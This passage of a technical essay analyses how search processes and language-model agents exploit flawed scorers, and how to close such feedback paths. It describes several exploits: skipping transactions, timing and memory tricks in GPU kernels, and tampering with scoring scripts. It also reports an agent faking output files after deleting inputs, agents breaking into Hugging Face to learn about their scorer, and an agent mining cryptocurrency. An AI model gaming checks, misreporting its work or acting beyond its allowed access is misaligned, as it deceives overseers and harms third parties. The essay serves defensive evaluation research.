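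### Adding an outer loop to small learners

The anecdotes describe searches that already had a feedback path, and the researchers rarely compared them with searches that lacked one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made such a comparison in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that could improve their results either by doing the task better or by changing the data they would receive later. They kept the task and the measure of success the same and tested whether an extra loop of selection changed which method the learners used.

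In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. Without this trick the first number has variance σ². The trick adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and saves σ² in the next round, so over time it pays if

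σ² > 0.25

An ordinary learner adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error. Its current prediction has no influence on the current numbers, so each adjustment moves the prediction towards zero. The trick has a real benefit, but it plays no part in how the learner adjusts its predictions.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, which keep everything the originals have learned, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that has been using the trick has easier numbers to predict, so its results look better and the outer loop copies it.

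The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the immediate reward, so it should defect.

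The ordinary learners in both tests almost never used the hidden benefit without the outer loop, but often did when the outer loop was combined with large populations. More frequent selection strengthened the effect, as did larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to use the benefit.

The effect appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, although the benefit of cooperating comes a round later. This happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier move. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one round.

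They then blocked the path with a method they call context swapping. The learners move to a different copy of the environment each round, so whatever one learner does for the future benefits the next learner to arrive. If a share c of the learners cooperate, a learner that arrives in a randomly chosen copy earns, on average, c − 1/2 by defecting and c − 1 by cooperating. The cooperator now ranks below the defector, although its action has the same effect on the environment as before. In the experiments, cooperation, the unwanted behaviour here, fell almost to its level without the outer loop, except in a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

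Of the older cases, this comes closest to a controlled test of the feedback-loop condition. The learners could influence their later inputs throughout. The behaviour appeared when an outer loop was added that let the benefit affect selection. It mostly disappeared when environments were swapped so that the benefit went to a different learner. However, the candidates were settings of small learners, not programs, and the ordinary learners followed calculated adjustments instead of blind variation. The tests were also built so that one simple change was enough to gain the benefit.

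A path can also arise without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, on its own, and it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner usually repeats its last move, most of its records of each action come from rounds that followed the same action. This makes cooperation look better than its immediate reward justifies. The designers had set the learner to ignore future rewards, but its past actions still affected its estimates.

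The last experiment simulated a news service in which recommendations change what users like and whether they stay. With 20 learners and selection every ten rounds, the outer loop improved accuracy, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Ordinary learners changed their users too, because every recommendation in this simulation does. Selection increased this change only for learners with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it for weaker ones. Context swapping did not work well here, so its success in the simple tests does not show that it will work in a more complicated environment.

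### Programs that spread without a score

Some searches, such as the one in *Computational Life* (2024), have no scorer. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, called an epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split it again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Their language had only ten instructions, for tasks such as copying a byte or moving a pointer.

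In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 epochs. This is consistent with the feedback-loop condition, because survival is itself feedback. A program that copies itself over its partner enters the next epoch as two programs instead of one. The Price equation includes such copies whether or not anyone measured or wanted them. A program that overwrites its partner with random bytes causes just as much damage but leaves no extra copies, so it doesn't spread. A blocking test could discard whatever a program writes to its partner. Self-copying programs would still occur by chance but could not take over.

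Scale and feedback both contributed to these takeovers, and the numbers help to separate them. In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000. If takeovers began at that rate throughout, the share of runs with one after 16,000 epochs, or 125 such periods, would be

1 − 0.997^125 ≈ 31%

which is not far from the observed 40%, considering that three events give only a rough estimate of the rate. The first appearance of a self-copier therefore looks like a rare accident that can happen at any time, as the argument from scale would predict. The spread is different. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a successful self-copier fills half the memory in a number of epochs proportional to the logarithm of the population, and 17 doublings take one program to 131,072.

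Even a working self-copier often fails, because its partner may overwrite it first. When the researchers planted a single handwritten one, it took over in 22% of runs within 128 epochs. If natural self-copiers had similar chances, the three takeovers in 1,000 short runs imply that about 14 appeared in runs that began with 131 million programs in total. At most about one in ten million starting programs would then be a self-copier, since some of the 14 probably arose later. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that most self-copiers came from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

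How often self-copying programs arise by chance depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copiers took over nearly all runs within 1,000 epochs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-copying programs in Lisp by random search. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write had 60 bytes, and a variant of the language reduced this to 25. Self-copiers planted in either language often took over quickly, but none arose from random programs, even after billions of executions. Self-copying had a large benefit, but the search never got close to it, as with the hardest function in Avida when no simpler function earned a reward.

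Copying also has to be reliable. In an earlier system called Coreworld, two-instruction self-copiers often took over, but a more complex self-copier that researchers had added died out because its copies accumulated errors.

### What nobody recorded

These cases are weak evidence about effects that never influenced a score, because in most of them someone investigated only after a score rose. H59 stood out because its Worth was 999, Ofria noticed copying speeds that should not have risen, and the deleted answer files were discovered after many programs suddenly got perfect scores. If those programs had opened network connections or damaged files that the scorer didn't use, probably nobody would have looked.

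A small calculation shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose that many searches produce 1,000 exploits, of which 100 raise a score and 900 do not. If researchers notice half of the first group and 1% of the second, they will know of 50 exploits that raised a score and 9 that didn't. About 85% of the known exploits will have raised a score, compared with only 10% of all the exploits. The collected cases therefore show that blind searches can find and keep exploits that improve their scores, but not how often the same searches run exploits of other kinds.

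The collection by Lehman and colleagues is also selective. They asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of 90 submissions, so it doesn't show how many searches ran without incident. They also point out that researchers usually treat such events as a nuisance, fix the fault and never publish it. Even exploits that raise the score must therefore be more common than the literature suggests.

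The better-documented experiments suggest that sufficiently simple effects are common even when they bring no benefit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave each of the 8.4 million characters in their starting programs a unique label, and any instruction that copied a character also copied its label. When no self-copier took over, the number of different labels still fell to about 3 million, at which point mutations created new labels as fast as accidental copying removed old ones. Programs overwrote parts of each other throughout, including in the 60% of long runs that ended without a takeover.

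## What searches driven by language models have shown

The argument for the feedback-loop condition assumes that a search has no model of the world and so never proposes a candidate for its side effects. A language model can write an exploit deliberately, so the assumption fails for searches that use one. The part of the argument about keeping candidates might still hold, since an effect that never reaches the score can't change it. The recorded cases are relevant to both parts. In the mildest, a candidate gives a carelessly written scorer the wrong output and changes nothing else. In others, it interferes with the process that measures it, and in the most serious, agents act on other people's machines.

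### A scorer that accepted unfinished work

Oved and colleagues were studying what such searches cost when they found the same exploit in each of the 69 best programs from a single run. They analysed 600 runs of three search engines, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which differ mainly in how they choose programs to build on. Each engine made 40 runs of 200 proposals on each of five tasks, and OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini wrote the programs. Three of the tasks come from computer systems: assigning requests to servers that run language models, sending data cheaply to several destinations, and ordering transactions so that they all finish early. The other two are geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem).

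As a control, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone, without earlier programs or scores. Each engine also made 8,000 proposals per task (40 times 200), but each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, because the prompt included the program to be edited and part of the archive. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, evolution scored at most 5% higher than sampling in 12 of the 15 combinations of engine and task. It scored 23 to 28% higher in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

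Before they checked the programs, one result had looked much better. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. The task consists of three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score is

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the total time that the schedules take. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. Its makespan was 46, which gives a score of about 21,277. The scorer checked that the transactions in a schedule formed a valid sequence, but not that the schedule contained all of them. Oved and colleagues then ran the programs again and gave each run credit only for its best program that placed all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

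*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes a less obvious version of the same exploit. OpenEvolve's best program completed two of the workloads but dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. This reduced the makespan to 200, compared with 227 for EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction. Because a partial version of the exploit already raises the score, even a blind search could approach the full exploit in steps.

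The exploit needs no side effect, because the scorer reads the faulty schedule as the program's declared output. Once the exploit appeared, selection spread it, as the feedback-loop condition predicts. In the worst run, more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

The scorers for the other two computer-systems tasks had flaws too. For each task, Oved and colleagues counted the runs whose best program failed a direct check:

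| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data | Plans that deliver nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| Assigning requests | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid output found | 0 of 120 |
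| Heilbronn problem | No invalid output found | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the two geometrical tasks check the output themselves, and no invalid program won on either task. This fits the condition, but it is weaker evidence than a blocking test because the tasks also differ in other ways. The misstated prices were the hardest to detect. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from the network data in the plan itself, so running the program again gave the same wrong price. Oved and colleagues noticed the error only when they compared the plan's network with the real one.

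### Chance and selection on the same task

Scores did not influence how the model wrote the independent samples, so the samples show how often the exploit arises without selection. Oved and colleagues count exploits only in the evolved runs, but their ratios allow an estimate for the samples. If 21,277 is 5.06 times the best score from sampling, that score was about 4,200. A single sample with the 3-of-300 exploit would have scored five times as much, so apparently none of the 8,000 samples contained it. EvoX's advantage stayed at 1.04 after the audit, which also suggests that the best-scoring sample was valid. The samples may still have included exploits that scored worse than the best valid program.

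Three of the 120 evolved runs ended with a winner that skipped transactions. The 120 runs made 24,000 proposals in total, so if each of the three exploits began with one lucky proposal, the model discovered the exploit about once in 8,000 attempts. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would miss it about 37% of the time. The independent samples' apparent failure to find the exploit is therefore unsurprising, and these figures don't show that evolution made it easier to discover.

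Evolution made the exploit much more common after it first appeared. In the worst run, at least 69 of the 200 proposals contained it, or about one in three. None of the 8,000 independent samples did, which puts the rate for independent sampling below about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. Chance is enough to explain why the exploit appeared, but not why one run contained so many copies.

The number of runs also affects whether an exploit is found. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the extreme version, so a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15% chance in three. According to the companion paper by Oved and colleagues, researchers in this field usually make one to three runs, so most would have missed the flaw in the scorer. This supports the argument from scale, at least for finding exploits.

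The result may also depend on the model. When Google's gemini-2.5-flash wrote the programs, all 118 winners that Oved and colleagues checked placed every transaction. If the true failure rate were still 3 in 120, a sample of 118 would contain no failures about 5% of the time, so this could be luck. Three winners on the data task still misstated their price.

### Kernel search, where speed is the score

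A GPU kernel is a small program that does one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Training a large AI model runs the same few kernels so many times that even a small speedup is valuable. Searches for faster kernels usually compare each candidate with a reference program written in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. The scorer first checks that the two programs give the same answers, then measures how much faster the candidate is.

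In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI published claims about the speed of kernels found by such a search, and later had to correct them. In its revised report, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the company acknowledges that existing tests of kernel generation have exploitable loopholes and cover too few conditions. It proposes a stricter benchmark and uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels before running them on the hardware.

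The laboratory behind KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel tasks, has also listed common exploits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes four:

- The program contains no new kernel and calls an existing library instead.
- The program contains a new kernel but never calls it.
- The program does nothing, and the scorer reads the reference program's answer, which is still in the same memory.
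- The program runs its calculation on one of the processor's work queues while the timer measures another, so the measured time is too short.

The first two present the wrong program as a solution, much like the incomplete schedules. The third uses a leaked answer, and the fourth distorts the measurement. Each raises the score within the same test.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) removed a leaked answer from their tests by running the candidate program before the reference program. The scorer had been running the reference immediately before the candidate, so the candidate could receive memory that still held the right answer. The new order works as a blocking test because it removes the score of a program that does nothing without affecting a kernel that computes the answer.

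Their main aim was to train a language model to write better kernels through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to produce highly scored answers. This differs from keeping programs in a store, since the score changes what the model will propose in future. A correct kernel earned

0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

and an incorrect one earned zero. A copy of the reference program runs at the same speed as the reference, so it earned 1.3 for no work at all. A genuine kernel with one small mistake earned nothing.

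The training method makes such copies especially attractive when a task is too hard. The model writes 16 answers to the same task, and the method compares each answer's score r with the others:

(r − average of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

If 15 genuine attempts fail and one answer copies the reference, the copy's value is √15, or about 3.9, and the model becomes much more likely to copy again. If instead eight genuine kernels run twice as fast as the reference and score 2.3 each, seven fail, and one answer copies the reference, the average score is 1.23 and the copy's value is only about 0.06. Successful genuine solutions can therefore remove almost all of the benefit of an exploit without any change to the scorer.

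Baronio and colleagues saw frequent exploits in their early experiments with a small model, though they report no rate. The model copied the reference implementation, inherited its code, or wrapped a broken kernel in a fallback that called PyTorch. They switched to a larger model, which was more likely to find genuine solutions. It still tended to write kernels for the simple parts of a task and leave the computationally heavy part to PyTorch, so they gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

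In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produced exploits. Their scorer records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none do. On KernelBench tasks that combine several operations, the share of exploits fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On tasks with a single operation, exploits made up 1.7% of the trained model's answers, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, a model from another team. AutoTriton's scorer had only required the program's text to contain the marker that declares a kernel, and the model sometimes wrote a kernel that it never called.

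The fall from 20% to 3% is what the feedback-loop condition predicts when an exploit stops earning reward. This isn't a complete blocking test, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often exploits occurred in training without the check. They do report that without the check, genuine performance stopped improving after about 50 steps.

Their check only required a program to run at least one kernel, so the model could still earn credit by writing a kernel for a trivial part of the calculation and leaving the rest to PyTorch. In one example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and treat it separately from exploits. The Stanford laboratory reports that new exploits keep appearing after people fix the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect.

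### Trying an exploit before it has paid

In Liu and colleagues' training, 20% of the model's answers were exploits before reinforcement learning had rewarded anything. For the feedback-loop condition, this starting rate is more important than the 3% at the end. The model may have picked up some of this behavior earlier, when Liu and colleagues trained it to imitate 8,000 sequences of kernel attempts by GPT-5. At the 20% rate, ten answers have an 89% chance of including at least one exploit. A blind search with a base rate of one in a billion would need about two billion proposals to have the same chance.

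A model of the world also makes long exploits much easier to find. In the earlier example of an exploit that requires five specific changes, a blind search needed about 10^20 proposals unless the intermediate steps survived. A language model writing such an exploit can make all five changes in one proposal. If it gets each change right nine times out of ten, 59% of its attempts will succeed. The intermediate steps need no reward because the search doesn't have to score them separately.

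Liu and colleagues describe a program that combined two tricks. It included a kernel to satisfy a format rule but never called it, and it skipped the real calculation in the mode that the scorer used for timing. A blind search would have to find both tricks by chance, while a language model can use what it knows about test programs to write them together.

*Tmax* (2026) reports two attempted exploits, both of which scored zero, by a model trained with reinforcement learning to carry out tasks through a computer's command line. In one task, the model was supposed to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it read the key directly from the cipher's code. It described this as cheating and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand, reasoning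 that the scorer probably checked only the final state.

In the second case, the deletion was an accident of the sort that the argument from scale predicts, and it didn't help the model. The cover-up was deliberate and relied on a wrong guess about the scorer. Earlier training may have rewarded similar tricks on other tasks, so the model's general tendency to try them could still come from selection, but the model didn't need to be rewarded for this particular exploit before trying it.

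Language models are more likely to guess an exploit when they have information about the scorer. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told language models to look for shortcuts and found that the models could pass 323 of 1,968 tasks by cheating. On one kernel task, agents with access to the scorer's code found an exploit twice, while agents without access missed it in all 49 attempts. Because the models were asked to cheat, these figures don't measure how often they cheat unprompted.

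Informed proposals also weaken a common side effect as evidence of a feedback path. The share of the time that a neutral side effect is present, a/(a + r), is tiny in a blind search whose proposals add the effect (a) far less often than they remove it (r). A language model might add a log file in one edit out of 20, simply because many programs in its training data write logs. If it removes the log in one edit out of 100, the share is

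0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

The search then produces log files most of the time, although they never improve a score. An engineer who sees them so often might wrongly conclude that the scorer rewards them.

Independent samples aren't a perfect control for this, because the model writes each one from scratch and the effects of a habit can't build up over many edits. A better control is to let the model make the same kind of edits while the search keeps or discards programs at random. Any side effect that is equally common under random selection comes from the model's habits. The blocking test still works, because if the log file is only a habit, preventing it wouldn't change the programs' chances of survival.

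The condition therefore still helps predict which exploits selection will make more common, but it no longer predicts which ones a search will try. Effects that selection does not act on can still be frequent if the model tends to propose them.

### Agents that acted on outside machines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

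The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, and had to retrieve a secret string to prove they had succeeded. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They began looking for a general way to make the scorer accept an impossible task as solved.

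Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without completing the tasks. They hesitated to rely on this because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check, so the strings alone would probably have been enough. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

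This case extends the feedback-loop condition. The agents acted outside their test environment because they expected the results to help their scores, although the attack had never earned a reward in that test. A blind search responds only to feedback paths that exist and that some candidate has already used. An agent with a model of the world can also respond to a path it only imagines, as these agents did when they acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

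The attack could still have affected the score. If it had revealed that the scorer made no further checks, the agents could have submitted their strings with confidence. But that route was long and depended on another company's computers and the agents' later decisions. Random variation would have had practically no chance of following it, since none of the intermediate steps improved a score.

Some of the agents' behaviour would also be hard to explain by selection among individuals. METR reports that agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to gain information for the group. In a blind search that compares candidates with each other, a candidate that sacrifices its own score to help its rivals tends to disappear. These agents could foresee the benefit to others. Some also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing their string too early,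 so they may have thought they had little to lose.

The incident happened during a test, so it doesn't show whether selection would have made such attacks more common. Earlier training could have encouraged the agents to look for ways around scorers, but METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training. The agents' motive is partly an inference from what they wrote, and METR had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

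The Hugging Face attack at least had an apparent connection to the score. A report from the end of 2025 on an AI agent called ROME describes network activity and cryptocurrency mining that the agent's task did not require. This behavior may fit the condition less well, because mining uses computing power that could otherwise go to the task, and the proceeds don't raise a score based only on the task's result. If the agent also expected no benefit to its score, this would be a clear case of an informed system trying an outside effect without a real or imagined feedback path.

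The mining would be a counterexample to the claim about keeping effects only if training made it more common for its own sake. Reinforcement learning can strengthen useless actions, because a method like the one in *Kevin* applies an answer's value to everything in it. The method encourages mining in a successful attempt as much as the steps that solved the task, and likewise discourages mining in a failed attempt. If mining is equally frequent in both, the effects cancel on average.

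Suppose, however, that attempts with mining succeed 60% of the time and those without it succeed 50% of the time, perhaps because an agent that explores more boldly is more likely both to mine and to succeed. Mining would then become more common by hitchhiking, even if it contributed nothing to success. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record how often the agent mined at the start and end of training, and then block mining in otherwise identical attempts. If the attempts succeeded just as often without it, mining itself did not improve the score.

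## Removing feedback paths, and the risk that remains

An engineer who finds a feedback path can often change the scoring so that the side effect no longer influences it. Every such change has a drawback, usually slower or less realistic evaluation, and most close one path but leave others open.

### Scoring an estimate instead of the clock

There are several ways to score programs by a fixed estimate of their speed instead of measured time, as the 2019 thread suggested.

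The simplest estimate of running time is the number of instructions a program executes. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses this count to train a language model to write efficient code, because the operating system's scheduling disturbs clock times. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) found that running times varied by 12% on average and instruction counts by 0.03%. If these figures are standard deviations, reliably distinguishing two programs that differ by 1% takes about 1,150 timings of each program, or one instruction count of each.

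Many tools read the count from a counter in the processor. This is still a measurement on a real machine, so it must include any work that the candidate hands to other threads or processes. A metered virtual machine avoids the problem by executing the candidate's instructions itself. It adds a fixed amount to a running total for each instruction and stops the candidate at a set limit. The blockchain Ethereum meters programs this way so that all its computers agree on what to charge for each one. The total doesn't depend on how fast or busy the computer is, but a metered virtual machine usually runs programs more slowly than the processor would.

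A simulator can also model the processor in detail. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) notes that simulated times are reproducible, but that simulation is often much slower and doesn't necessarily match physical performance.

The main drawback of any estimate is that it can differ from real speed. In an instruction count, an instruction that waits for data from memory counts the same as a quick addition. *COFFE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 to 1.0 between instruction counts and running times on four benchmarks. But a search selects programs for low counts, so it will tend to find programs whose counts understate their running times.

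One of the physics searches in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* scored programs that calculate the outcomes of particle collisions only by their number of arithmetic operations. The best program needed 47.7 times fewer operations than the starting program but ran only 5.9 times as fast, so each remaining operation took about eight times as long on average. Under six different weightings of the operations, some of which counted a division as up to 16 additions, the reduction was between 47.7 and 57.2 times. Better weightings would therefore not have closed the gap between the reduction in operations and the speedup, which presumably comes from time spent outside the arithmetic, such as moving data.

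A search can also exploit errors in the estimate, but this favors programs that are slower than estimated, not programs that change their surroundings. To limit the loss, the search can time a few finalists on real hardware, as STOKE does. Measured time then affects only the final choice among them, and the search doesn't use the result to generate new candidates.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

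A candidate that can write to the scorer can raise its own score, whatever the scorer is meant to measure. The usual protection is to run the scorer as a separate process whose files and memory the candidate can't change. The scorer should receive the candidate's output as data and never execute it.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this protection with language-model agents that try to improve a machine learning model. In many such projects, the script that calculates the test score is in the same folder as the code the agent edits. Atinafu and Cohen compared four arrangements, using scripted attacks that changed the script and also read the test data during training. They ran 120 trials of each arrangement with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both:

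| Protection | Attacks on the scorer that worked | Attempts to use test data that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring with a clean outside copy | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Agents without instructions to cheat changed the scoring in about half of the trials when they could, and scoring with the outside copy reduced successful tampering to zero. The rate may not apply to other agents, because the trials used two kinds of agent in equal numbers and would give the same result if one kind always changed the scorer and the other never did. The scripted attacks show that protecting the scorer is not enough, but an engineer who had watched only these agents would have concluded that it was, because none of them tried to read the test data.

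Protecting the scorer increased the median running time by 25 to 31% with these agents. With an agent that made no changes, both protections together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen did not consider attacks on the operating system and acknowledge that their file log can miss reads by processes the agent starts. They suggest having the operating system enforce the restrictions instead.

The protected scorer in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* similarly uses tests and a scoring rule that stay fixed throughout the search.

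### Fresh state and protected timing

If every run starts from the same files, memory and inputs, a candidate can't benefit from anything it or its ancestors left behind. Atinafu and Cohen do this by copying the whole project into a new folder for each trial.

Fresh state is harder to arrange when the score depends on real hardware. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a test system for GPU kernels from the chipmaker Nvidia. An instruction count would not be enough here, since the purpose is to use a particular chip as fully as possible. The system therefore measures time but controls the conditions:

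- Each submission runs in its own process, so it can't alter the scorer's state for later submissions.
- Only one submission at a time runs on a given chip, at a fixed clock rate.
- Before each timed run, the system clears the chip's cache (its fast temporary memory) and copies the inputs to new addresses, which makes saved answers harder to reuse.
- It tests correctness several times with random inputs, and times each submission 150 times after warm-up runs.

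The system also checks that the timing functions are unchanged and that no work continues on hidden threads. A language model reads the code before it runs, and a person reviews any program that might become a new baseline. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimizing agents, these checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The largest group, 259 submissions, used less numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 replaced functions that the scorer relied on for timing. These figures cover only exploits that the checks could detect, and Lin and colleagues designed some of the checks after seeing what the agents did.

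They also calculate the shortest time that the hardware allows:

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

A kernel with measured time T then earns the score

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min)/(T_base − T_min))

where T_base is the time of a good existing kernel. If T_min is 50 microseconds and T_base is 100, a kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and one at the physical limit scores 1. But if an exploit reduces the measured time to 10 microseconds, the formula gives 5, far more than any honest kernel could earn. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below T_min as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. In a search, this inspection has to happen before the score influences which programs survive.

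The limit can also be wrong, because it depends on the sizes of the inputs and not their values. A legitimate kernel that takes advantage of repeated data might beat it. The check also misses exploits whose times are physically plausible.

These protections exclude some legitimate programs. The system forbids using several work queues at once because they can hide work from the timer, but some legitimate kernels would benefit from them. It also uses PyTorch's standard memory management, which can put other kinds of kernel at a disadvantage on tasks that need more than half of the chip's memory.

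### Checking outputs and re-running winners

The scorer should calculate the result from the candidate's output, as the scorers did for the circle-packing and Heilbronn problems, instead of accepting a number the candidate reports. But a difference between the reported and recalculated results does not prove that the candidate cheated. In Atinafu and Cohen's trials without edits, the two differed in 7 of 120 cases with one language model and 4 of 120 with the other.

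Checking outputs on random inputs catches common errors better than rare ones. A program that is wrong on a share q of inputs passes m random tests with probability

(1 − q)^m

so a program that fails on 10% of inputs passes four tests about 66% of the time. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* makes four tests much more informative by restricting what a candidate can do. Programs in the operation-count search may not choose different instructions for different numerical inputs, so each performs a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Two formulas of this kind that differ at all give different results for almost every input. A wrong formula can pass only if its error is below the tolerance of one part in a million, or by extraordinary luck. The restriction excludes any honest method that needs to branch on the data.

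When a thorough check is too slow to run on every candidate, an engineer can apply it only to candidates that would otherwise win. Oved and colleagues went through each finished search in order, kept track of the best score that had passed the check, and re-ran a candidate only if it would beat that score. This took about six re-runs for each search of 200 proposals.

The second scorer must not share the first one's flaw. On the data-sending task, both scorers shared the misstated prices. An audit at the end also comes too late to influence the search. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs because all of the top programs were exploits, with no valid program near the top to replace them. They recommend recording during the search what the audit will need, such as the number of transactions each candidate completes. If the search uses that number immediately, invalid programs never become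 parents.

### What the scorer sends back

A language model can learn from the scorer's messages as well as from its scores. In the searches that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes, the scorer at first returned full error reports, and 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed where the scorer's file was stored. An audit of 103 runs found no program that used this location or read files outside its own folder. The true rate could still be almost 3% of runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence.

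In two runs, the model deliberately used the error reports to retrieve information that its programs had calculated. Neither run returned the hidden test data. The researchers later restricted the feedback. A scorer that returns only a few fixed error codes closes most of this path, but it makes honest mistakes harder to fix. A compromise is to give detailed messages for public practice inputs and only a pass or fail for the hidden ones.

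### Testing whether a path is closed

The blocking test examines one candidate at a time. To find out whether a change has worked for a whole search, an engineer can run the search twice, once with the path open and once with it closed, and keep everything else the same. In both searches, they record how often the effect occurs among the candidates tried and among those kept. The percentages in this table are invented to show how to read the results:

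| Search | Share of tried candidates with the effect | Share of kept candidates with the effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path open | 12% | 30% | The effect raises the score |
| Path closed | 0.1% | 0.1% | The change worked |
| Path closed | 4% | 10% | The effect still reaches the score |
| Path closed | 5% | 5% | The model often writes the effect anyway |

The share of exploits among tried candidates matters because it measures exposure to harm during evaluation. It rises with the share among kept candidates, since new candidates inherit code from their parents.

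One pair of searches isn't enough, because all copies of an exploit in a search may come from a single lucky proposal. Even 40 searches with the path closed may be too few. If an exploit wins 2.5% of searches with the path open, and closing it changes nothing, there is still a 36% chance that no exploit wins any of the 40. Starting both kinds of search with the effect already present in a few programs takes less compute, because the engineer can see whether it spreads without waiting for the search to discover it.

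In any one search, hitchhiking can look like an open path. Over many searches with different starting programs, selection should disfavor an effect that merely accompanies useful code about as often as it favors it. If selection keeps favoring the effect, the engineer can return to the blocking test and apply it to individual candidates. Atinafu and Cohen's comparison shows whether tampering succeeds with the path open and closed, but it can't show whether selection spreads tampering, because their trials don't build on each other.

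### What better scoring cannot remove

Better scoring reduces the expected number of damaging runs, N·p·h, only if it changes what the search tries. It can even increase that number by making tests faster. If one instruction count replaces about 1,000 timings, the same machines can test up to 1,000 times as many candidates, which increases N by the same factor.

Preventing harm during evaluation requires containment: no network connection, limits on disk space and running time, and disposable copies of any data the candidate can reach. These measures mainly reduce h, the chance that an exploit does damage.

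The winning program can still contain side effects that did not help it win, even after an engineer has closed every feedback path. Instruction counting discourages this a little, because useless code raises the count. After the search, an engineer can also delete each part of the winning program in turn and restore only the parts that the result depends on.

In informed search, a language model may also act on a mistaken belief about the scorer, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Telling the model about the scorer's checks might discourage exploits, but it could also help the model look for gaps.

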